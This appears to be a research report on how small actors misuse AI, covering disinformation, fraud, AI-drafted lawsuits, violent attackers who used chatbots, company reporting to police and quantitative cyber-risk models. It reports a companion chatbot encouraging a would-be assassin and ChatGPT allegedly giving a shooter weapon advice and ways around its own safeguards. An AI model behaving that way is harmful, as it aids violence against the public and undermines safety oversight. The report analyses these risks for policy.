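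Suppose a complaint to a public body takes 20 hours to write and two hours for officials to handle. Someone who spends 20 hours a week on complaints creates two hours of work a week for officials. If AI cuts the writing time to one hour, the same person can file 20 complaints a week and create 40 hours of work, enough to occupy one official full-time, even though each complaint is no worse than before.

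In February 2023, the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld received about five times its usual number of submissions. It blamed AI and temporarily stopped accepting stories. Shah and Levy point out in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) that a magazine can hire more editors, but American federal courts can't simply hire more judges or refuse to hear cases.

### How much computing power a campaign needs

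In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) calculated the computing power one actor would need for four kinds of harmful campaign. Puri based the scale of each campaign on past events, then estimated the work small AI models would have to do to match it. All the models had fewer than 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so they could run on consumer hardware.

| Campaign | Past events behind it | Simulated output |
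|---|---|---|
| Political disinformation | Automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets on Brexit in two weeks | 50,000 to 100,000 posts in 15 to 30 days |
| Fraudulent emails to a company's staff | The theft of over $46 million from the network company Ubiquiti in 2015 | 2,500 to 25,000 messages in 15 to 30 days |
| Phone fraud with a cloned voice | Scams reported in a 2023 survey | A live conversation, with replies in one or two seconds |
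| Fake nude images for blackmail | DeepNude, a program with over 95,000 downloads in its first week | 75,000 to 150,000 images in 50 to 100 days |

A single Apple M2 Ultra or Nvidia V100 chip could handle much of the estimated range for every campaign, and neither chip was under US export controls. Ten V100s would exceed even the highest estimates, and Puri found that a set would cost only thousands of dollars on eBay. The largest version of the Brexit campaign, 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each in 15 days, works out to only about eight tokens a second.

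Puri also estimated the computing power behind five ordinary uses, including a day of transcription at a 20-seat call centre and a study of the shapes of 559 proteins. Each needed more than any of the campaigns, although Puri describes harmful and ordinary use as overlapping. A limit on computing power low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore also stop all five ordinary uses.

The study measures only computing power. Puri acknowledges that models this small may not be able to carry out the campaigns, though small models have improved since. The email simulation assumes that the criminal already has access to the company's email accounts, and the Brexit simulation leaves out the work of running 13,000 social media accounts. Getting that access and running those accounts may be harder than arranging the computing. Puri also argues that a modest campaign can matter because many people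 think the Brexit campaign influenced the vote, but the number of posts doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind.

### Propaganda with very few people

John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff, fled to Moscow after an investigation into computer hacking and extortion. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, linked 167 websites to him in an early count recorded in the AI Incident Database. The sites posed as independent local newspapers in the United States. The sites and 15 films on his YouTube channel spread false stories that drew more than 37 million views on social media.

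The network has grown since. TechNadu's *CopyCop Expands Russian Disinformation Campaigns with 300 New Fake Websites in 2025* reports that the security company Recorded Future counted at least 200 new sites since March 2025, as well as 94 aimed at Germany. Euromaidan Press' *The Register* reports that the network runs its own language models, based on Meta's open-weight Llama 3. No AI company can therefore cut off its access to them.

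Dougan is not a clear example of a small actor, however. Recorded Future concluded that he very likely runs the network with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Nobody outside the operation knows how much he could do without that support, or how many other people are involved.

Propaganda's effect is also much harder to measure than its volume. In November 2025 the operation imitated the New York Post's gossip pages and claimed that Ukraine's president had bought Bill Cosby's former townhouse. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s biggest disinformation machine isn’t RT—it’s run by a Florida ex-cop* (2025), the story received 19.8 million views across 5,087 posts, or about 3,900 views per post. Some people may have viewed it several times, and viewing it doesn't mean they believed it. The story also needed thousands of posts to spread beyond the fake site, and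 although AI can write such posts, it can't guarantee that anyone will look at them.

Among the other cases, networks and companies drew the largest audiences. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a coordinated network that used synthetic presenters and AI-written scripts about the war in Ukraine. One person or an office of staff could run such a network. Semafor's *Paid actors, AI writing* found over 45 million YouTube views for American political videos connected to a single marketing company, which used AI to write the scripts but paid actors to read them.

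Money seems to be the motive in some of these cases. *Facebook's News Slop Economy* (Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of 340 Facebook pages that published invented news to earn advertising revenue. Such a publisher profits from a click whether or not the reader believes the story, so its income is weak evidence of political influence.

### Fraud

Fraud seems well suited to a single operator because a swindler needs only a few victims and much of the work is conversation. If a swindler held 30 conversations a day and one in 300 led to a payment, he or she would find a victim every ten days. An AI that held 3,000 conversations a day with the same success rate would find ten victims a day.

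How often this happens is much harder to establish. Puri cites an FBI figure of $2.9 billion lost to business email fraud in 2023, but that total doesn't separate lone operators from gangs, or fraud with AI from fraud without it. The Ubiquiti theft shows that criminals could steal large sums this way seven years before ChatGPT.

Figures from security companies need even more caution. In a 2023 survey by McAfee, a quarter of American adults said they had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. Several people can know the same victim, so Puri's label for the case, "affecting ~25% of Americans", overstates what the survey found.

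Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues tracked a particular set of scam advertisements during Canada's 2025 federal election. *The Sources and Response to Scams Using AI and Fake News Websites* reports that the number of Facebook pages they had identified behind the advertisements grew from just over 40 to 83 in a week. Nearly 40% of the advertisers disclosed no location, so the number of pages does not indicate how many people ran them.

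About 60% of Canadians who thought they had seen the advertisements said they recognised them as false immediately, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Social Media Platforms Host and Profit from Scams*. The rest realised only later. People who still believed an advertisement was real would not be in either group, so the survey probably understates how many were fooled. It also doesn't show how many lost money.

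These sources support the claim that AI makes fraud cheaper to attempt, but none measures how much one person can steal with it. The case of the extortionist who attacked at least 17 organisations is better documented, but that crime began with break-ins.

### More lawsuits without lawyers

Americans can usually bring a federal civil case without a lawyer. Shah and Levy found that, excluding prisoners' cases, the share of cases with a self-represented party held steady at about 11% for about two decades, until 2023. It then rose to 14.5% in fiscal 2024 and 16.8% in fiscal 2025. The number of these cases reached 41,490 in 2025, up from an average of 23,210 a year before 2023. Almost all of the increase came from plaintiffs, and the number of cases with lawyers did not fall.

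The public got access to ChatGPT all at once, which makes it difficult to prove that AI caused the rise in self-representation. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, used prisoners as a comparison group because they rarely have free access to the internet. Self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points more among other people than among prisoners in the same court districts, or 5.7 points after an adjustment for earlier trends.

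However, prisoners already had no lawyer in about nine in ten of their cases, so that share had little room to rise. The difference remained when the researchers used log odds, a scale that partly allows for this. All three researchers work for the AI company micro1, but the court records are public.

Differences between types of case are better evidence that AI mattered. In civil rights cases, where plaintiffs usually have to write out a complaint, the self-represented share rose from an average of 26% to 38%. In intellectual property cases, it rose by only half a percentage point. There was no increase in California's small claims courts, where lawyers are not allowed to appear and a claim is a one-page form, so AI saves little drafting.

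AI-written text is also becoming common in complaints. Shah and Levy ran an AI-text detector on 200 complaints from each year. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026. Because the sample is small, the true figure for 2026 could be anywhere from about 13% to 24%. The sample includes complaints filed by lawyers, although ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts* presents 18% as the share among people without lawyers.

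AI-written filings may be even more common in state courts. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI writing in more than a third of civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection cases, filed in two California counties in 2026.

### Many occasional filers and a few prolific ones

AI seems to drive this increase mainly by bringing in newcomers, rather than by helping individuals file many cases. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that 79.4% of complaints with strong signs of AI drafting came from people with no earlier case in the sample, compared with 70.2% of other complaints. Some of these people may have sued elsewhere before.

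A few people use AI to file court documents on a large scale. *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* (Hill, 2026) describes a Florida man who had sent a trial court more than 70 documents since April 2025, many of them AI-generated. He had been a lawyer, so AI probably helped him more with speed than with legal knowledge. In November 2026, an appeal court ordered the clerk to reject any further filings from him unless a lawyer in good standing signed them.

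A court can stop one prolific filer with a ban, but that does not work against thousands of unconnected people who each bring one case, some of whom will have good claims.

Both kinds of filer add to the court's work. By spring 2025, self-represented cases generated 158% more entries (documents, orders or hearings) in each court's records during their first six months than before AI, according to Shah and Levy. Entries per case rose by 38%, which implies about 87% more cases. Cases with lawyers also had 23% more entries each, so lawyers may be using AI to write more. So far, cases aren't taking longer to finish.

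The people being sued also have to respond. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports a law firm's finding that self-represented employment lawsuits rose by 49% in 2025. Defendants can use AI too, but a company that hires lawyers still has to pay them to check and answer the claim.

### Australia's workplace tribunal

Australia's Fair Work Commission, which handles unfair dismissal claims, has had a similar increase. Until 2023 it normally received just over 30,000 applications a year, according to Gadens' *The impact of generative AI on the Fair Work Commission*. It received 44,075 in the year to June 2025. Its president, Adam Hatcher, expected 53,000 to 54,000 the following year and said the rise roughly coincided with ChatGPT's release, according to QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission president reveals perfect storm as AI funding cuts hit*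 (2026). The Nightly's *AI-fuelled surge in unfair dismissal, other claims ‘placing strain’* reported 44,039 applications by the end of April, which put the year on course for about 53,000.

HFW's *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent?* reports Hatcher's observation that the growth was in the Commission's traditional types of case. This makes it less likely that the new powers the government had given the Commission caused the growth, but it doesn't rule out other causes, such as more dismissals.

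Hatcher also tried ChatGPT himself. According to Dynamic Business, he told it that he had been dismissed, supplied a few basic facts and received an application ready to file, along with a witness statement. This could save an honest worker days of effort, but it could also give someone else a plausible statement describing events that never happened.

### What people without lawyers gain

Without AI, some people would not bring a case. The National Center for State Courts' *GenAI revolutionizing court filings* gives the example of a homeowner who paid a contractor $25,000 for work that was never done. A chatbot wrote a decent petition that needed only minor changes. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* quotes a litigant who has no legal training, speaks English as a second language and calls AI "a game changer".

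AI has not made these cases more likely to succeed in court. Cohen-Sasson found that judges dismissed 61.1% of completed cases with complaints flagged for AI use and 53.6% of the others. AI may not have caused the difference, because people with weaker cases may be more likely to use it. Too few cases reached a judgment to show whether win rates differed. Cohen-Sasson distinguishes access to drafting, which has clearly improved, from access to justice.

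More self-represented litigants may still be getting something from their cases. Shah and Levy found that the number of self-represented cases settled within six months rose from about 390 to over 900 per quarter, while outright wins remained below 1% of resolved cases. Some settlements probably compensate people who would once have given up. Others may be payments by defendants avoiding a larger legal bill, and the records don't show which are which.

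The poorest litigants may not benefit most from AI. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after AI became widely available. AI removes much of the cost of writing a complaint, but a federal court still charges $405 to file one.

### Which institutions relied on effort

Clarkesworld, the federal courts and the Fair Work Commission all accepted submissions from almost anyone and relied on the effort of preparing a submission to keep the number manageable. The Commission says in guidance reproduced by Wolters Kluwer (2026) that AI lowers "administrative, cognitive and emotional barriers" that used to make some applicants give up before filing.

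Other institutions and readers used effort as a sign of quality. Dougan's sites imitate local newspapers because a professional-looking paper used to suggest that somebody had paid for a newsroom. Legal citations were likewise a sign that the writer had done some research. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, AI-flagged complaints had 37% more citations per thousand words than other complaints, yet judges dismissed them more often.

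The effort of filing a lawsuit seems to have kept out good and bad claims in similar proportions. Among self-represented cases resolved within six months, the share that judges dismissed rose only from about 60% to 63% after AI made filing easier, while the number of cases roughly doubled. If effort had mainly kept out bad claims, dismissals should have become much more common. Slower cases may turn out differently.

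Courts are now looking for other ways to manage the volume. *Mopping up AI Slop* (Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara, 2026) reports that since 20 October 2026, anyone who uses AI to prepare documents for the Fair Work Commission has had to disclose it, verify the content and make a declaration. These requirements may discourage invented facts, but an honest applicant with a weak case can comply and still file. *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) reports a British Columbia appeal judge's warning that courts would not always have time to explain why an AI-generated argument was baseless.

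AI could also help courts read filings. Route Fifty's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) describes one test, along with a critic's fear that mistakes could send the wrong person to prison. Higher fees would reduce the number of claims, but they would most hurt people who already can't afford a lawyer. California's small claims courts have a simpler protection in their one-page form, which limits how much a claimant can ask a judge to read and never took much effort to fill in.

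## Violent attackers and extremists who used chatbots

AI-written complaints and scam messages mostly waste other people's time or lose them money. Chatbots also appear in the records of people who set out to kill. These cases are closer to the fear behind the argument about lone attackers. Few of them are well documented in public, and the sources range from a judge's findings after six days of psychiatric evidence to untested claims in a lawsuit.

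A chatbot might give an attacker encouragement, general information or an ability they lacked. If a search engine would have turned up the same information, the chatbot saved some time but probably made little difference to the attack. Search engines are a poor source of encouragement, though, because they don't hold conversations.

### The Windsor Castle case

On Christmas morning in 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of December talking to Sarai, a chatbot companion he had created on the app Replika. Terrorism researchers often cite the case as a warning about chatbots.

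The timeline in the court record makes the chatbot look less important. According to *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023), Chail formed his plan in early 2021 and applied for police and military jobs partly to get closer to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December. The judge found that the idea of killing the Queen came before Chail's psychosis and was not a product of it.

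Sarai's replies sometimes encouraged Chail and sometimes discouraged him. When he asked on 22 December whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, the chatbot reassured him that he could. Two days later it said it would never let him die, but agreed that they would be united in death. Chail told a psychiatrist that being with Sarai in the afterlife was a large part of his motivation. Two of the three psychiatrists, including the prosecution's, thought the chatbot might have strengthened his intentions.

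But on 11 December the chatbot had also told him that his purpose was to live. Chail told police that he remembered this while hiding in the grounds, realised he was not a killer and walked up to the officer. The judge accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan. Chail received nine years in custody, beginning in a secure hospital.

Sarai gave Chail no skill that he lacked. It gave him company, some encouragement and, by his own account, a reason to stop.

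### Three attacks since 2025

On New Year's Day 2025, Matthew Livelsberger blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, and Fortune (2025) reported that seven people nearby had minor injuries. He had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks. The sheriff called this use of ChatGPT a "game changer" (CBS News, *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*) and said it was the first such case he knew of on American soil (Michigan Public, 2025).

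OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given only information already public on the internet, along with warnings, Scripps News reported. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but its account fits what police disclosed. Livelsberger was also a Special Forces soldier who had served twice in Afghanistan (Fortune, 2025). He probably knew more about weapons than most people who might ask a chatbot about them, and a search engine would probably have helped him nearly as much.

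The second case is a bombing in Delhi in November 2025. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the American think tank CSIS, cites a charge sheet that India's National Investigation Agency filed in May 2026. In it, the agency reportedly alleges that the main accused, who had links to a branch of al-Qaeda, used both YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about making an explosive device. This is closer to a chatbot giving someone an ability. However, it is an accusation about what he tried to learn, and it doesn't establish whether the answers were right or contributed to the bomb that went off.

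The third case is the least settled. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home, and five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. More than two dozen others were wounded. CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* describes documents filed in December in a lawsuit against OpenAI. They allege that she played out the scenario with ChatGPT dozens of times and that it helped her make a weapon accessory.

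*Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes similar allegations from a media investigation in November. In September, an American journalist had reported that the chatbot also taught her how to get around its safeguards, and the Canadian government said this raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*).

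If the allegations are true, ChatGPT gave her practical help and let her rehearse the attack in conversation. She might have found the practical help elsewhere, and nobody has shown that the accessory changed how many people died. Rehearsing the attack would have been much harder with a search engine.

| Case | What the attacker already had | What the chatbot supplied | Would a search engine have served? | Type of record |
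|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windsor Castle, 2021 | A plan and a weapon | Company, encouragement and some discouragement | No | Judge's findings |
| Las Vegas, 2025 | Special Forces training | General information | Probably | Police statements |
| Delhi, 2025 | Alleged links to a terrorist group | Allegedly, instruction on a device | Perhaps, since he also used YouTube | Prosecution's charges |
| Tumbler Ridge, 2026 | Not established | Allegedly, violent role-play and practical help | Not for the role-play, unclear for the rest | Lawsuit and press reports |

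### Would AI make attackers more competent?

In the CSIS brief, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian expect AI to strengthen existing trends, including violence by individuals and small cells with no formal organisation. They predict "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors" but no dramatic rise in sophisticated attacks. Untrained attackers often fail because of stress, inexperience or poor organisation, and Byman and Subrahmanian think AI cannot remove these problems.

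Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another American think tank, is more worried. In *Overlooking the obvious*, a September 2026 opinion piece in Breaking Defense, he argues that AI companies concentrate on weapons of mass destruction when guns and explosives already kill thousands of people a year. He writes that technical incompetence and poor logistics are major reasons attacks fail, and that better access to information can overcome both.

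Brobst compares pairs of attacks and attributes most of the difference in deaths within each pair to knowledge, planning and logistics. The Boston Marathon bombers killed five people by his count, while the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168. Attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino and 130 in Paris.

The Oklahoma City bombing shows how much knowledge can matter, but the bombers got theirs from military training, manuals and a novel, decades before chatbots. The Paris attacks are a weaker example because the attackers were a coordinated team from an organisation with money and combat experience. A chatbot can help someone plan an attack, but it can't supply other attackers who are willing to die.

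The two sides differ mainly over why attacks fail. Suppose 100 amateurs attempt an attack and 70 fail, 20 for lack of information and 50 because they panic, attract attention or lack practice. An adviser that supplied all the missing information would raise successes from 30 to 50. If 50 of the 70 had instead failed for lack of information, successes would rise to 80. Neither CSIS nor Breaking Defense gives such a breakdown. The biology trial with beginners somewhat supports CSIS, since most participants failed even with AI, though partly because the models gave wrong advice.

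The four cases slightly favour CSIS's position. None clearly shows AI enabling an attack that would otherwise have failed. Livelsberger had more training than most attackers, and the bomb killed nobody else. Chail got into the castle grounds without any known help from AI and stopped because he changed his mind. Tumbler Ridge could support Brobst's position if the claims about practical help hold up in court.

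Organised groups are also experimenting with AI. Brobst reports that Islamic State has given its supporters a guide to AI tools, and that a study found Boko Haram, a Nigerian extremist group, using AI to plan attacks and deal with faulty weapons. A guide for supporters can reach people who act alone, even though the groups themselves aren't small actors.

### Can a chatbot radicalise someone?

Recruiting an extremist used to take a lot of one person's time. *When AI Agents Recruit* (Yeo, 2026) gives the example of Muhammad Wanndy Mohamed Jedi, a Malaysian member of Islamic State who built a following on Facebook and Telegram by talking to sympathisers informally and presenting himself as a religious authority. Yeo, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, argues that AI agents could do this work on a much larger scale by looking for vulnerable people,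 approaching them under invented identities and keeping up a personal conversation with each one.

Yeo found no evidence that anyone had yet used chatbots for radicalisation in an organised way. The article gives two examples of a milder effect, in which a chatbot agrees with its user and so reinforces existing beliefs: Chail, and two teenagers whom Singapore detained in 2024 after they pledged allegiance to Islamic State following long conversations with chatbots. Yeo concludes that the chatbots were not the main source of radicalisation in either case.

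That reading of Chail's case is fair but incomplete, because Yeo leaves out the chatbot's reply that helped to stop him. A chatbot that mostly agrees with its user can strengthen any impulse the user expresses, and Chail expressed both a wish to kill and doubts about killing.

In all of these cases, the person contacted the chatbot first. Yeo's main proposal, a ban on AI agents making the first contact with people, would therefore have changed none of them. The ban is aimed at a future danger, AI agents that seek out recruits. Someone who built such an agent could start thousands of conversations, but as with fraud, the number of people approached is a poor guide to how many would respond. CSIS points out that most people who see extremist propaganda reject it, and that most isolated people never become terrorists.

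### How often attackers want complex weapons

None of the four attackers is known to have sought a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Chail tried to buy a gun illegally and settled for a crossbow. Livelsberger used fireworks and fuel despite his training. According to CSIS, guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade.

That figure counts the weapons attackers used, so it doesn't show how many would have preferred something worse. Someone who wanted to use a disease but ended up with a rifle is counted as a gunman. The recorded weapon can therefore understate what the attacker wanted. Chail's crossbow, for example, was his second choice.

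CSIS also explains that organisations prefer simple methods because a failed experiment wastes money, embarrasses the group and gives the police a chance to find it. Most groups also have supporters whom they don't want to infect. These reasons apply less to a person acting alone, who has no organisation to protect and may expect to die anyway.

CSIS therefore thinks the bigger danger comes from cults such as Aum Shinrikyo and from individuals who want mass death for its own sake. The FBI has begun to use the term "nihilistic violent extremists" for people driven mainly by hatred of society and a wish to see it collapse. CSIS writes that many of them seek mass casualties but gives no number, so its claim supports the view that the motive exists but doesn't help estimate how common it is.

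### What attackers tell a chatbot

Kaczynski was hard to find partly because he told nobody what he was doing, whereas people who confide in a chatbot leave a record, often well before they act.

For most of December, the plainest evidence of what Chail intended was on an app company's servers. On 5 December, 20 days before he entered the castle grounds, he told the chatbot he was an assassin, and on 17 December he named the Queen as his target. He wrote in his journal that he had lied to almost everyone except Sarai. He sent his sister and about 30 other people a video announcing his plan only four minutes before he gave himself up.

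Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025, eight months before the shooting. Livelsberger's questions were much less revealing. Many people want to know whether fireworks are legal in Arizona, so a question like that means little unless somebody connects it with others. A chat record is most useful when a person states an intention rather than only asking for facts.

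### When companies call the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles such conversations. Software scans for signs of violence, and trained staff read whatever it flags. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

The software flagged Van Rootselaar's account. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* reports that about a dozen employees discussed telling the police, but management decided against it. OpenAI banned the account instead. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that staff had not seen the credible and imminent planning that OpenAI's rules then required for contacting the police.

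O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since relaxed its rules for reporting accounts, because someone planning violence may never mention a target, a method or a date, and that it would now report the same account. The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT, because she had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. Nobody knows whether a report in June would have prevented the shooting the following February.

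The process worked as intended in a Florida case. A 25-year-old financial analyst kept contacting his former girlfriend after she ended their relationship in March 2026, and told ChatGPT that he planned to kill her by the end of the month. OpenAI's software flagged the conversations, its staff reviewed them, and the company told the FBI, according to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese account based on American reporting.

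The FBI passed the records to the county sheriff about six days before the arrest. Detectives compared them with messages he had sent the woman directly, judged the threat credible and arrested him on 29 May, according to iFeng's *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026). He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, the first two with an ankle monitor.

It isn't certain that OpenAI prevented a murder. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that the man had told ChatGPT he had bought several guns, but that his lawyer later said he owned none. The article also dates the threats to March, while Huxiu dates them to May. If March is right, his deadline had passed about two months before the arrest. But he was already harassing the woman, and he told ChatGPT that she didn't know about the threats.

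Other companies also report users to the police. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas.

### How many reports, and how many mistakes

OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. The company gave no breakdown by outcome or place (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026), and there is no baseline to compare the figure with (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). OpenAI has promised a fuller report in early 2027.

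The figure is much larger than the number of emergency requests OpenAI receives from the authorities. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026, up from 10 in the previous six months. OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of those 10. The figures cover different periods, but OpenAI now seems to contact the police about dangerous users far more often than the police contact OpenAI.

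Mistakes are hard to avoid because attackers are so rare. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and 500 of them are planning an attack. Software that catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everyone else will flag 450 planners and about 50,000 other people. If human reviewers then clear 99% of the wrongly flagged users and keep 90% of the flagged planners, the company will report 405 planners and about 500 people who were not planning an attack. Looser rules for reporting users to the police would catch more people like Van Rootselaar, but also more people who were writing fiction or venting anger.

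American law allows companies to disclose users' data in an emergency but doesn't require them to, according to Huxiu. Van Dort (2026), in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, argues for a legal framework for reporting serious online threats. Brobst wants AI companies to work with the police to find suspicious accounts even when users haven't clearly broken the rules. CSIS is more cautious, warning that officials may trust a computer's risk score too much and that surveillance meant for terrorists can spread to everyone else.

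OpenAI is also changing how ChatGPT responds during conversations. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under limits OpenAI announced in October, ChatGPT will give users of all ages less detail about past mass attacks and will be able to end a chat with someone who is fixated on violence. The limits could interrupt the kind of rehearsal alleged at Tumbler Ridge, but they could also cut short a conversation that would have revealed a plan, or send the person to another chatbot.

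Publicity about arrests may have the same effect. Huxiu raises the concern that people who know a company may report them will stop confiding in its chatbot, including some who need help. A person who wants to avoid reviewers can run an open-weight model, and no company will read those conversations. CSIS counted 368,944 text-generating models available for download on a single website in May 2026.

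## Risk models and danger thresholds built around small actors

Trials, criminal cases and court records show some of what people can do with AI, but not how likely a disaster is or how much harm it would do. A company about to release a model still has to decide how much protection the model needs. Some researchers try to calculate the expected harm. Most AI companies take the simpler approach of naming a level of ability they consider dangerous and adding protections once a model reaches it.

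### Attackers on a scale of five

One of the most detailed public calculations comes from SaferAI, a French nonprofit. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted cybercrime, sabotage and spying. Each model specifies a type of attacker, a type of victim and a broad kind of attack. The attacker types come from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which grades operations on a scale of operational capacity (OC).

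| Level | Roughly comparable to | What SaferAI modelled |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | A hobbyist | Fraudulent emails |
| OC2 | One capable person working for weeks, with up to $10,000 | Data theft, and selling access to hacked companies |
| OC3 | Ten professionals working for months, with up to $1 million | Knocking services offline, and ransomware against small and large companies |
| OC4 | A hundred specialists working for a year, with up to $10 million | Sabotage of small and large infrastructure |
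| OC5 | A thousand people working for years, with up to $1 billion | Spying by a state |

Only the three scenarios at OC1 and OC2 clearly involve small actors. A ten-person gang at OC3 is a borderline case.

Murray and colleagues dropped combinations they thought unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. This kept the work manageable, but the models therefore can't show whether AI would make such an attack realistic. That is what people who worry that AI is lowering the skill needed for attacks most want to know.

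### Four factors multiplied together

The expected yearly loss in each scenario is the product of four factors:

attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

An invented example shows why small changes in the factors matter.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 200 | 300 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
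| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $50,000 | $60,000 | 1.2 |
| Expected yearly loss | $2 million | $8.1 million | 4.05 |

The loss quadruples even though no single factor rises by more than half. A trial that measured only the chance of success would show a 1.5-fold uplift and miss most of the increase in loss.

Murray and colleagues compare the logarithms of the ratios to find each factor's share of the increase, since logarithms turn multiplication into addition. In the example, the first three factors each account for 29% of the increase, and damage accounts for 13%.

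SaferAI calculates an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of success at each stage. It takes the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and assumes that an attack fails if any necessary stage fails. This is a simplification, because real attackers can sometimes recover from a partial failure.

The column without AI is the baseline. For the real models, SaferAI took the baseline figures from police forces, government agencies, security companies and the press, mostly covering the few years before criminals used AI widely. An expert reviewed each model. The data are poor because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks.

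### From test scores to yearly losses

The researchers then estimated how AI would change each factor. They tied these estimates to two sets of hacking tests, so anyone could update the result when a new model scored higher. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, which SaferAI ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

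Human experts made the estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts had to imagine an AI that could solve a particular test task and everything easier, then estimate factors such as how many attackers there would be. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at five levels of difficulty. They discussed their disagreements at a workshop and then estimated everything again.

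For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI replaced the panel with the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five fictional cybersecurity experts. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

Finally, a computer simulation combined the estimates. Each round picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplied the values. Repeating this many times produced a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure. Taking all the values in a round from the same expert avoids mixing, for example, one person's high estimate of the number of attackers with another's low estimate of damage.

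### What the nine models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected loss was higher with the best AI of autumn 2025 than without AI, and higher still if AI could reliably do everything in the two sets of tests.

Fraudulent email, the only scenario with an amateur attacker, had the largest increase at 2025 levels of AI ability. Claude attributed this to AI already being able to write personalised messages and collect information about their recipients. But the increases weren't consistently larger for weak or strong attackers across the scale, so the models don't settle whether AI helps beginners or experts more.

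All four factors contributed, and none was the main driver everywhere. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, because Claude expected attackers to worry about the police and run short of infrastructure. Break-ins investigators documented in 2026 suggest that this expectation was too cautious, since the agents in one campaign tried more than 1,200 websites in about three weeks.

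Murray and colleagues also looked for signs that AI would let attackers move up to bigger victims. They found little sign of this in the ransomware models, where successful attacks increased a lot against small companies but only modestly against large ones. The results from the infrastructure models were mixed. More attackers tried large facilities, but successful attacks rose less there than at small ones. The ransomware result fits the real cases, in which people using AI agents mostly got into badly protected systems.

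### How far to trust the numbers

Claude and human experts both made estimates for ransomware against small companies. Their estimates of an attacker's chance of getting through a stage differed by only 6% on average, but Claude's figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts also expected a much larger increase in total losses, in places more than ten times larger. If Claude's estimates were too low here and in the other eight risk models, those models understate the risk. It is also possible that the human experts' estimates were too high.

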